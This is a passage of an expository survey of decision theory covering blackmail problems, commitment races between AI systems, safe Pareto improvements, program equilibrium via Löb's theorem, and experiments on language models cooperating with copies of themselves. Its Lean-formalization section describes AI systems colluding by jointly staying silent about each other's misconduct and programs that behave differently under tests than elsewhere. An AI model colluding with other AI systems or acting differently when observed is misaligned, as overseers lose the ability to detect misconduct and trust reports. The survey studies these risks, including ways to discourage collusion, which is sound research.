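The predictor in XOR Blackmail makes no threat, since the termites are there or not regardless of what the recipient does. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with Mechanical Blackmail, in which the harm itself depends on a forecast. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his victim. He has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless she sends him $1,000 within a day. He cannot stop the program once it is running, so he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay.

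If she learns that the program is running, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so he can safely threaten anyone who follows either theory. FDT recommends refusing, because if her procedure's output were "refuse", he would have foreseen it and left her alone. Like the hitchhiker in the desert, followers of CDT and EDT would pay to bind themselves beforehand.

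FDT does not recommend refusing every threat. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer. Someone who would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000, while someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000e on average, so FDT recommends refusing only when e is below 0.001. At an error rate of 0.0009, a refuser loses $900 on average, and FDT recommends refusing even to a victim who has already received the demand and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. At 0.0011, the average loss is $1,100, and FDT recommends paying.

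That unlucky refuser is the hardest case for FDT. Schwarz gives a starker version in *On Functional Decision Theory*, in which someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain she will never face anything like this again. He thinks she should obviously pay. As with the hitchhiker, he is judging her act, while Yudkowsky and Soares are judging her policy.

Schwarz's alternative for the hitchhiker, changing what she values, also works against blackmail and against low offers in the ultimatum game. CDT would recommend refusing blackmail if the victim were proud enough to prefer ruining both herself and the blackmailer to submitting. The drawback is that she has to value the revenge for its own sake. Her pride protects her only if the blackmailer can recognize it, just as FDT protects only someone whose refusal he can predict.

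The blackmailer may have an answer to both kinds of refuser. Suppose he starts the program against everybody, without predicting who will pay. Refusing then no longer prevents threats, so FDT recommends paying the $1,000. This policy seems to defeat FDT, unless he adopted it because he expected his victims to pay. In that case the policy itself depended on a prediction, and the victims again have a reason to refuse. What each side should do then depends on which of them settled its policy without regard to the other's.

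### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what can happen when both sides reason this way. His example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, because the other's best response is to swerve. Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their acts are both "bullies" and "cowards". They make threats when they expect the other party to give in, and they give in to credible threats however they arose, so each agent gains by committing first.

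An agent commits "first" if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, even if the other committed earlier in time. If one agent works out that another will never accept less than $6, it does best to settle for $4. It might have done better by fixing its own demand before thinking about the other agent. The other agent is in the same position, so each has a reason to commit quickly, without working out what the other will do.

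The danger is that both succeed. Suppose two agents are dividing $10 and each can demand $6 or $4. If both demand $6, the total exceeds $10 and neither gets anything.

| | Other demands $6 | Other demands $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Demands $6 | $0 | $6 |
| Demands $4 | $4 | $4 |

If neither can see the other's demand, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to demand $6 one-third of the time. Their demands are then incompatible in one case out of nine, and each averages $4, the same as it would get by always making the lower demand.

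Agents can still end up fighting when both mean well and hold reasonable standards of fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains in utility, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they are dividing $10, the first agent's utility is the number of dollars it gets, and the second's is the square root of that number. The Nash solution gives the first agent $6.67 and the second $3.33, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them $6.18 and $3.82. If each insists on its share under the solution that favors it, their demands total $10.49 and they end up fighting.

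Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes even intelligent agents to commit before they are wise enough to see this coming and make better commitments. Both would benefit if they learned more first, but each is better off committing a little earlier than the other. To the objection that people seldom ruin each other in this way, he answers that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas a program may be able to alter its own code, and that concern for reputation may restrain such agents less. When he first learned about updateless choice, he resolved to be updateless, and he is now glad that he could not make the resolution binding. He presents the problem as a serious possibility but is not certain about it.

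The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could resist such influence by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster. The original idea protects an agent from bullying, but two agents who both follow it each choose a demand without predicting the other's, so the demands may be incompatible.

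### Softening the collision

Graded refusal is one remedy for small overlaps between demands. An agent that thinks $5 is fair and meets a demand for $6 accepts it most of the time, so a modest disagreement wastes about a sixth of the money on average instead of all of it. But the rule discourages large demands only if the other party considers it before choosing a demand. If the other party has already committed to demanding $9, perhaps because it expected a more compliant agent, refusing 45% of the time lowers both parties' expected payoffs without changing the demand.

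Another remedy is to make failed bargaining less harmful. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. It addresses cases such as two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. They need not agree on what is fair, and they keep making the same demands.

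The parties could agree that if bargaining fails, they will simulate a war and abide by the result instead of fighting a real one. Another method is to use a surrogate goal. An agent appoints a representative that cares slightly more about some new, harmless thing than about what the agent really values, so that anyone making threats will target the new thing. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

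Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a victim's secret. The victim's representative gives in to 90% of such demands, and the blackmailer publishes the secret in the other 10% of cases, which costs the victim $1,000,000 and the blackmailer $100. Each threat then costs the victim $100,900 on average and earns the blackmailer $890. Now suppose the representative cares slightly more about a worthless token than about the secret. The blackmailer threatens to burn the token instead, which costs him nothing. If the representative gives in as often as before, each threat costs the victim $900 on average and earns the blackmailer $900, so both are better off.

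This is an improvement only if he would have made the threat anyway. If publication would cost him $1,000,000 too, as in Mechanical Blackmail, then threatening to publish the secret would lose him $99,100 on average, and he would leave her alone. Threatening the token would earn him $900, so the surrogate goal would lead him to make a threat that he otherwise would not have made.

DiGiovanni discusses a related risk that parties may demand more because they expect the arrangement to protect them if bargaining fails, much as insured people may take less care. A party will therefore want to know that joining will not make the other side more aggressive. One condition, called participation independence, is that each side demands what it would have demanded if the other had not joined. This condition still allows someone to demand 60% whether or not the other side joins, even if she would have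 demanded only 50% had she known beforehand that the other side would not join.

DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under demanding conditions, each party will prefer to take part, and none will end up worse off than if it had given in completely. The parties must commit independently of one another, although DiGiovanni now thinks this may not be essential. Each must be able to verify how the other would have acted in situations that did not arise, and must not expect those who opt out to bargain harder. If several improvements are possible, each better for a different party, choosing among them is a new bargaining problem.

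In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments the parties can check afterwards. For some settings they find efficient methods for deciding whether such an improvement exists, and for others they prove that the problem is computationally hard. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that rushes to commit to a demand could therefore lose the chance to use a surrogate goal to limit the harm from committing too early. He expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not think this is certain enough to rely on.

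### Does anyone gain overall?

When the sum is fixed and both players are already in the game, acausal reasoning can change how they divide the money and may reduce the total they receive, but it cannot increase that total. In the ultimatum game, two followers of CDT share the full $10, with one taking $9 and the other accepting $1. Two followers of FDT who agree that an even split is fair also share the full $10. If they disagree by a dollar about what is fair and use graded refusal, their combined payoff averages $8.32.

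Willingness to refuse low offers can benefit both players when the expected division affects whether they meet at all. Suppose taking part costs the responder $2. If she will accept $1, she can foresee losing $1 overall, so she stays at home and neither player gets anything. If the proposer can predict that she will refuse less than $5, she takes part and gains $3, and he gets $5. Like the hitchhiker's willingness to pay, her willingness to refuse lets them make a deal that benefits both. Refusing blackmail can also prevent real losses when blackmailers would sometimes carry out their threats. Otherwise, it only means that the victim keeps $1,000 that the blackmailer would have received.

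Commitment races count against FDT, but they are not peculiar to it. Followers of CDT who can bind themselves have the same reason to do so early. An updateless agent has the advantage of not needing a means of commitment, such as signing a contract or throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. But this also makes it easier for the agent to get stuck with a demand that it settled on before it knew whom it would meet.

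Whether acausal bargaining goes well therefore depends largely on whether the parties have compatible ideas of fairness. Arbital argues that once others use graded refusal, nobody gains by claiming more or less than others consider her fair share, so people have a reason to settle on a common standard. But this does not determine which standard they should choose. If everyone thought that proposers deserved $7, responders could accept an offer of q dollars, where q is less than 3, with a probability slightly under 7 / (10 − q), and the rule would support a $7 to $3 split as firmly as an even one.

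## Programs that read each other's code

Being willing to refuse a bad offer helps an agent only if the other party can tell that it would refuse. Computer programs can in principle tell how each other will act by reading each other's source code. The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma played once, with the same payoffs as in the game against a copy: 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code and then cooperates or defects.

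### Cooperating with an identical program

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that can cooperate in this game. It compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they match exactly, and defects otherwise. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 1 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 0, because CliqueBot defects.

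In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) generally defined two programs as a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium, but so are two programs that always defect.

Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could get if the others did their best to minimize her payoff. In this game that minimum is 0. Two players could therefore agree to submit one program that always cooperates and another that cooperates three-quarters of the time, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 1.25. Each program would defect if the other's code differed from the agreed text. Being able to read code lets players enforce such an agreement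 but doesn't determine which agreement they should make.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text and ignores behavior. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with one irrelevant comment added. Howard's version, written in BASIC, and McAfee's, written in the notation of mathematical logic, would also defect against each other. A player could give her program a list of acceptable opponents, but she would have to anticipate each one.

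### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A program called FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. A statement is provable if a finite series of logical steps leads to it from the axioms. Because numbers can encode programs and proofs, arithmetic can express statements such as "this program cooperates with that one" and "this statement has a proof".

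When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent, because each one's act depends on what it can prove about the other. If each instead ran the other's code to predict its act, neither would ever finish.

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, says that if arithmetic can prove the statement "if X is provable, then X is true", then it can prove X itself. This is surprising because anyone who trusts arithmetic believes that implication about every statement, including false ones. But arithmetic cannot prove the implication for a falsehood such as 0 = 1 unless it is inconsistent. As Levine notes in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

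Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument is then:

1. The first FairBot cooperates if B is provable, and the second cooperates if A is provable. Arithmetic can prove both of these facts from the programs' code.
2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable, and so is B.
3. By step 1, both FairBots would then cooperate, so "A and B" would be true.
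4. Arithmetic can carry out the reasoning in steps 2 and 3. It therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".
6. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft in 2012. LaVictoire and colleagues show that two FairBots with different code also cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even if they use different axioms.

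The outcome depends on which act requires a proof. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a program, CupodBot, that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots both defect, although the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the six steps above with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped.

FairBot is unexploitable, which means it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and if the axioms are true, so is anything proved from them. A player facing FairBot therefore cannot get more than 1. If FairBot cooperates, her program does too and she gets 1, and if FairBot defects, she gets 0 or less. So two FairBots are also a program equilibrium.

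FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 1 when it could have gotten 2 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot and with itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) shows that, among programs defined by what they can prove, a program must consider how its opponent treats third parties in order to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot.

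### Searches that come to an end

A computer could not run FairBot as described, because the program might search forever for a proof that does not exist. Critch's version considers only proofs up to a length k and defects if it finds none. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two of these bounded FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. This may be surprising, since a proof about the result of a search seems likely to be longer than the proofs the search covers. It is less clear how large k must be, and Levine lists this as an open problem.

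PrudentBot is harder to adapt. To show that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's proof search fails. The original PrudentBot does this using the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The proof may be too long for a bounded version to find.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) describes a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates outright, so every program in the chain cooperates too. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 runs on average. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

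Against this program, a player who always defects gets 2 in 5% of games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.1, whereas she would get 1 by cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation is her best response as long as ε is below one half. The program can still be exploited, since it loses 1 whenever it cooperates outright with a defector.

The method is harder to extend to three players because each run would have to simulate two opponents. At an ε of 5%, each run would start an average of 1.9 more runs, so the simulations might never end. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study programs that avoid this problem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). These programs cannot reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of randomness.

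Players do not have to agree on one of these methods beforehand, because all of the programs except CliqueBot can cooperate with each other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that FairBot cooperates with the simulating program. The simulating program cooperates whenever FairBot does, so Löb's theorem applies much as it does when FairBot plays a copy of itself. PrudentBot cooperates with both if it tolerates an opponent that occasionally cooperates with a defector.

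### What Lean has checked

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong by hand. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the theory of bounded programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code. The proofs cover the bounded form of Löb's theorem, cooperation between bounded FairBots, and matches between many other programs.

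The outcome of one of these matches, FairBot against CupodBot, was an open problem. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof about the two programs into an equally long proof of the reversed statement, so the two must do opposite things. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues then examined a game in which each player must submit one of eight programs, including FairBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and one that always defects. They used Lean to settle 34 of the 36 possible pairings. The other two depend on an unsolved question about how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed. Whether a bounded PrudentBot cooperates with itself depends on the same question.

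The game has three groups of equilibria. In one, players always cooperate, and in another they always defect. In the third, they choose among several programs at random, and both cooperate 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits FairBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, usually with FairBot alongside more trusting programs. When they added two programs to the list, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation.

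They regard this cooperation as a danger because two AI systems that are supposed to report each other's misconduct could cooperate by both keeping quiet. They therefore tested what happens when programs know less about each other. In one experiment, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% likely that its opponent was a program it would cooperate with. When its information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold depends on the eight programs used, but the result suggests that overseers could discourage collusion by limiting what AI systems learn about one another.

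### Strategies written in ordinary language

Proving how a realistic program will behave is usually impractical. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that no general method can verify what arbitrary programs do, and that one neural network cannot interpret another's parameters well. They suggest writing strategies as readable code and having a language model interpret it.

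In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player submits a short document in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units of money and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Glass entered nine strategies and had each play every strategy, including itself, in both roles. Utility was the natural logarithm of one plus the money received, so receiving half the money raised a player's utility about five times as much as giving half away lowered it.

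The top three strategies each shared only under certain conditions. "Mirror", which shares with anyone who would share with it, finished first with 59.06 points. "Generous", which always shares, came eighth with 48.08, and "Selfish", which never shares, came last with 40.43. Two other language models matched 79 and 78 of the first model's 81 decisions, so the results do not depend much on which model acts as judge.

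When Mirror plays against itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its instructions. Two FairBots cooperate in a similar position because of Löb's theorem, but here the judge had to choose, and chose sharing. Glass concedes that logic did not require this, but thinks the judge correctly inferred what someone who wrote such a strategy would want. Players who rely on such a judge therefore also rely on its tendency to cooperate.

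The second- and third-placed strategies did not share with each other. One punishes any player that is generous to selfish players, while the other punishes any player that would take from Generous. Each treats the other as the offender, as in a commitment race between agents with different ideas of fairness.

### What is left once the program is running

LaVictoire and colleagues describe the game between programs as analogous to Newcomb's problem, and alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work. But there is an important difference. A player who submits a program causes her opponent's response, because the opponent's program reads hers. CDT therefore takes that response into account. If she expects to face FairBot, her options include:

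| She submits | Her program | FairBot | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 |
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 |
| A program that always defects | Defects | Defects | 0 |
| CupodBot | Cooperates | Defects | −1 |

CDT recommends either of the first two. She doesn't need to believe in logical dependence to choose one, just as the hitchhiker wouldn't need to believe in it to sign a binding contract before the driver judged her.

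*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) finds the same pattern in a version where each player adjusts a number instead of writing a program. Raising one player's number makes both players more likely to cooperate, because each player's behavior depends on both numbers. Players who start out undecided and change their numbers only for their own benefit move toward cooperation if, with the payoffs used here, the effect on the other player's behavior is more than half as strong as the effect on their own. CDT gives the same threshold, since cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and the other's cooperation raises it by 2.

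Glass argues that FDT does better than CDT when strategies are open. A dictator gets more from each individual decision by keeping the money than by sharing it, so Glass thinks causal reasoning recommends Selfish. That is true for a dictator who decides afresh in each round, but the players in Glass's game choose only which document to submit. A causal reasoner who expects others to read that document has good reason to submit something like Mirror.

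Acausal reasoning can still matter when players choose what to submit. If a player is sure that her opponent will submit a program that always defects, nothing she submits can earn more than 0, so CDT permits her to submit the same program. If she thinks her opponent reasons as she does, EDT and FDT give her a reason to choose a program that cooperates with itself. She then faces the dilemma against a copy, except that she chooses a program instead of an act. Glass compares what players who want to maximize everyone's total payoff should submit if they choose individually and if they treat their choices as one. The best strategies were conditional in both cases, so the choice of decision theory made little difference there.

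Once both programs are running, neither can affect what the other has read. FairBot follows its rule and needs no decision theory, but a player might instead submit a program that works out which act is best. If that program follows CDT, it will defect, because its act has no effect on its opponent's. FairBot will then find no proof that the program cooperates, so it will defect too, and both will get 0. A causal reasoner who foresees this should not submit a program that follows CDT.

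An evidentialist program can have the same problem. If it works out FairBot's move before choosing its own, its choice is no longer evidence about that move, and EDT recommends defecting. FairBot again finds no proof of cooperation and defects. The evidentialist program would do better to choose without working out FairBot's move first. FDT recommends cooperating either way, because FairBot's response depends on the output of the program it has read. A program that has worked out FairBot's move is in the same position as the traveller when she reaches town, and the same objection applies. If it knew FairBot was going to cooperate, it could get 2 by defecting, but FairBot never cooperates with a program that would do so.

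This argument for cooperating requires the code to determine the act. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always replace a program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. For example, an opponent might see only how a program behaves in certain tests, and the program could behave differently elsewhere. They prove that if both players can do this, the only outcomes that programs can sustain without randomizing are the equilibria of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. FDT would not help these players, since the opponent's response would not depend on the hidden change. They could still have an acausal reason to cooperate if they reasoned alike, but reading the code would not add to it.

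CIMCIC, another program from Critch, Dennis and Russell, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". It cooperates with itself, with FairBot and with Oesterheld's simulating program, and no opponent can exploit it. Its test is close to the one FDT uses, and it can apply the test without first working out what the opponent will do.

Reasoning of this kind can also go wrong. A related program, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every opponent if its search is long enough, contradicting the claim by Critch and his coauthors that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the statement it is looking for, which would make it defect. Löb's theorem then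 implies that such a proof exists. CIMCIC avoids this problem because a proof that it defects would make it cooperate. Ordinary logical implication therefore cannot supply the account of impossible suppositions that FDT still lacks.

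## AI agents facing copies of themselves

A firm that deploys many AI agents often runs them all on one language model. The agents then share weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, and may also receive the same prompt. Real software can therefore face the dilemma against a copy. Each agent needs only the information that the other is the same model in the same position, and does not have to read the other's code as FairBot does.

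Two instances with the same weights and prompt can still choose differently, because a language model usually picks each word at random, using probabilities that the weights and prompt determine. The instances have the same probability of cooperating, x, but each makes its own random draws. One instance's choice gives it evidence about the other's only if the first instance does not already know x, as with the two strangers who took the same version of a course.

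The table shows how much evidence there is under four beliefs about x. The payoffs are again 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone, so EDT recommends cooperating when the match probability is above 0.75.

| Belief about x | Match probability | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.50 | Defecting |
| Any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.67 | Defecting |
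| Either 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.82 | Cooperating |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1.00 | Cooperating |

EDT recommends cooperation only if the instance thinks the model leans strongly one way but doesn't know which. A developer could end the cooperation just by measuring x and including its value in the prompt.

FDT's recommendation depends on what counts as the procedure's output. If the output is x, each instance averages x points, so the best output is 1 and both should cooperate. If the output is the choice that results from the random draws, the case for cooperating is weaker, because the other instance does not share those draws.

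### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how nine language models respond to being told how similar another agent is to them. They told each model to maximize its own points in a single prisoner's dilemma, and that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. The prompt defined similarity as how alike the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. The researchers collected ten responses from each model at each similarity score from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10. Their payoffs are the ones above with 1 added to each, which does not affect the choice.

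| Models | Behavior as the score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, reach full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperate at 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

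When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The six models in the top row were therefore responding to the score, not just inclined to cooperate.

The models' written reasoning supports this. Kundu and colleagues had another language model classify the considerations in each response. Throughout, the models gave prominent attention to their own payoffs and seldom mentioned the players' total payoff. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses. GPT-5.4 mini instead argued, as game theorists do in reply to Hofstadter, that defecting is dominant and both players reason alike, so both will defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same argument at a score of 100%. This may be why its cooperation collapsed at the highest scores, since the argument seems stronger the more alike the players are.

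The experiment used fairly inexpensive models at a low reasoning setting, and stronger ones might behave differently. Each score is based on only ten responses, so the 70% figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

### Why the threshold is 0.5 and not 0.75

Kundu and colleagues explain the switch to cooperation with a concept they call a similarity equilibrium. Suppose all players follow the same strategy, s, and one of them considers switching to another strategy, s′. She assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b, and will otherwise stay with s. The original strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no switch would raise her expected payoff on that assumption. With two players, the condition is:

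u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s)

Here u is her payoff, with her own strategy listed first. If b is 0, nobody else switches strategy when she does, and the condition defines an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, everyone switches with her, and the condition selects the strategy that is best when everyone uses it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. The value of switching away from each is:

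EU(switch to defecting) = b × 0 + (1 − b) × 2 = 2 − 2b

EU(switch to cooperating) = b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1

When b is above 0.5, 2 − 2b is less than 1, so nobody gains by abandoning mutual cooperation, and 2b − 1 is more than 0, so mutual defection is unstable. When b is below 0.5, a player does gain by abandoning mutual cooperation, and mutual defection is stable.

The match-probability rule gives 0.75 for the same payoffs because r includes matches that happen by chance, while b measures only how strongly the other player's choice correlates with the agent's. The near copy in the earlier example had a 60% chance of sharing the agent's procedure and otherwise tossed a coin, which gave a b of 0.6 and an r of 0.8. For such a player, b = 2r − 1, so an r of 0.75 is equivalent to a b of 0.5, and the two rules agree.

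But a prompt that describes another agent as "60% similar" could mean that r is 0.6 or that b is 0.6. If r is 0.6, cooperating is worth 0.2 and defecting is worth 0.8. If b is 0.6, cooperating is better by 0.2. The models' switch between 60% and 80% does not show which reading they used, because one threshold, 0.75, lies inside that range and the other, 0.5, is just below it.

Varying the payoffs is more informative. In the original game, a cooperator gives up 1 point to give the other player 2. Kundu and colleagues also tried games in which the other player gets 5 or 10, which lowers the threshold for b to 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold for r to 0.6 and 0.55. In these games, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B cooperated nearly every time once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%. This fits treating the score as b rather than r, because the threshold for r is always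 above one half. Gemini 3 Flash also switched sharply at about 50% in the original game when it used more reasoning. Not every response followed this pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 once justified cooperating at 80% with a calculation that treated the score as r.

Similarity equilibrium describes models' behavior less well with three players. In a game where each player decides whether to contribute to a shared pool, the threshold is again 0.5, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B never cooperated more than 42% of the time. Some games also have no similarity equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of how models behave and do not try to settle whether an ideally rational agent would use it.

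### Scores that carry no information

EDT recommends cooperating only if the score is evidence about what the other agent will choose, and the models often didn't check whether it was. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when the prompt said a score existed but was unavailable. The prompt's wording also affected choices. Gemma 4 31B defected when the agents were described as 20% different instead of 80% similar, and with the "different" wording it cooperated only if the difference was 0%.

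Kundu and colleagues also told models that the score came from comparing two random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls, one assigned to each agent. Such a score carries no information about how either agent reasons, yet Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more when it was high. The score had little effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, but when it was 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively.

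The researchers then measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers to real test questions, and told the models the result before they played. When the questions were moral dilemmas, the models averaged 0.73 points each, compared with the 1 point each would get from mutual cooperation. When the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions on which the models often gave different answers, they averaged 0.02. But when the models read each other's exam answers and reasoning and judged for themselves how similar they were, they gave higher similarity scores and averaged 0.62 points.

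Agreement on test questions is a poor substitute for b. As in Sobel's example of two players who each expect to cooperate, two models that both defect 99% of the time will nearly always agree, even if neither's choice is evidence about the other's. A model that cooperates because of a high score is also easy to exploit, since anyone who can fake the score can get it to cooperate and then defect against it.

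### Training that rewards defection

Further training can change how a model treats its copies. In August 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, one of the six models that had responded to similarity, on 32 dilemmas against another instance of itself. In one dilemma, two market stalls decide whether to cut prices. In another, two instances each write a haiku, and the payoffs depend on whether the poems mention a river. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner" or "cooperate".

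The model produced 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers graded each response by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15. Training then made responses more likely if their grade was above the group's average, and less likely if it was below.

Suppose 12 of the 16 responses cooperate and 4 defect. With the usual payoffs, the grades are:

Cooperating: (11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 = 0.47

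Defecting: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.60

The group's average is 0.75, so training encourages defection and discourages cooperation. The same happens in every mixed group, because defecting earns 1 point more against any given opponent and a defector also faces one more cooperator than a cooperator does.

Each gets 1 if all 16 cooperate and 0 if all 16 defect. In both cases every score equals the group's average, so training changes nothing. The advantage of cooperating with a copy is that a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors, and subtracting the group's average removes that advantage from the grade. The grade then reflects only the comparison used in causal decision theory, in which one choice varies while the others stay fixed.

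After 70 rounds of training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when the researchers asked which decision theory is correct. On 130 multiple-choice questions about its attitudes, 24 answers changed from EDT's view to CDT's and 2 changed the other way. Seven of the 24 concerned predictors, although every training prompt involved a copy.

The change depended on how the question was worded. Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma, the model answered yes in 18 of 20 trials, compared with none before training. But when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where many members favor cooperating, recommends irrational behavior in that dilemma, the model answered no in all 20 trials, as it had before training.

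Some of the defection that training encouraged was consistent with EDT and FDT. In half of the prompts, an instance that defected alone received 10 points instead of 2. With that payoff, EDT recommends cooperating only if r is above 11/12, or about 0.92. Two instances that can randomize would do best by each cooperating with probability 9/16, which would earn them about 2.5 points each on average, compared with 1 if they always cooperated.

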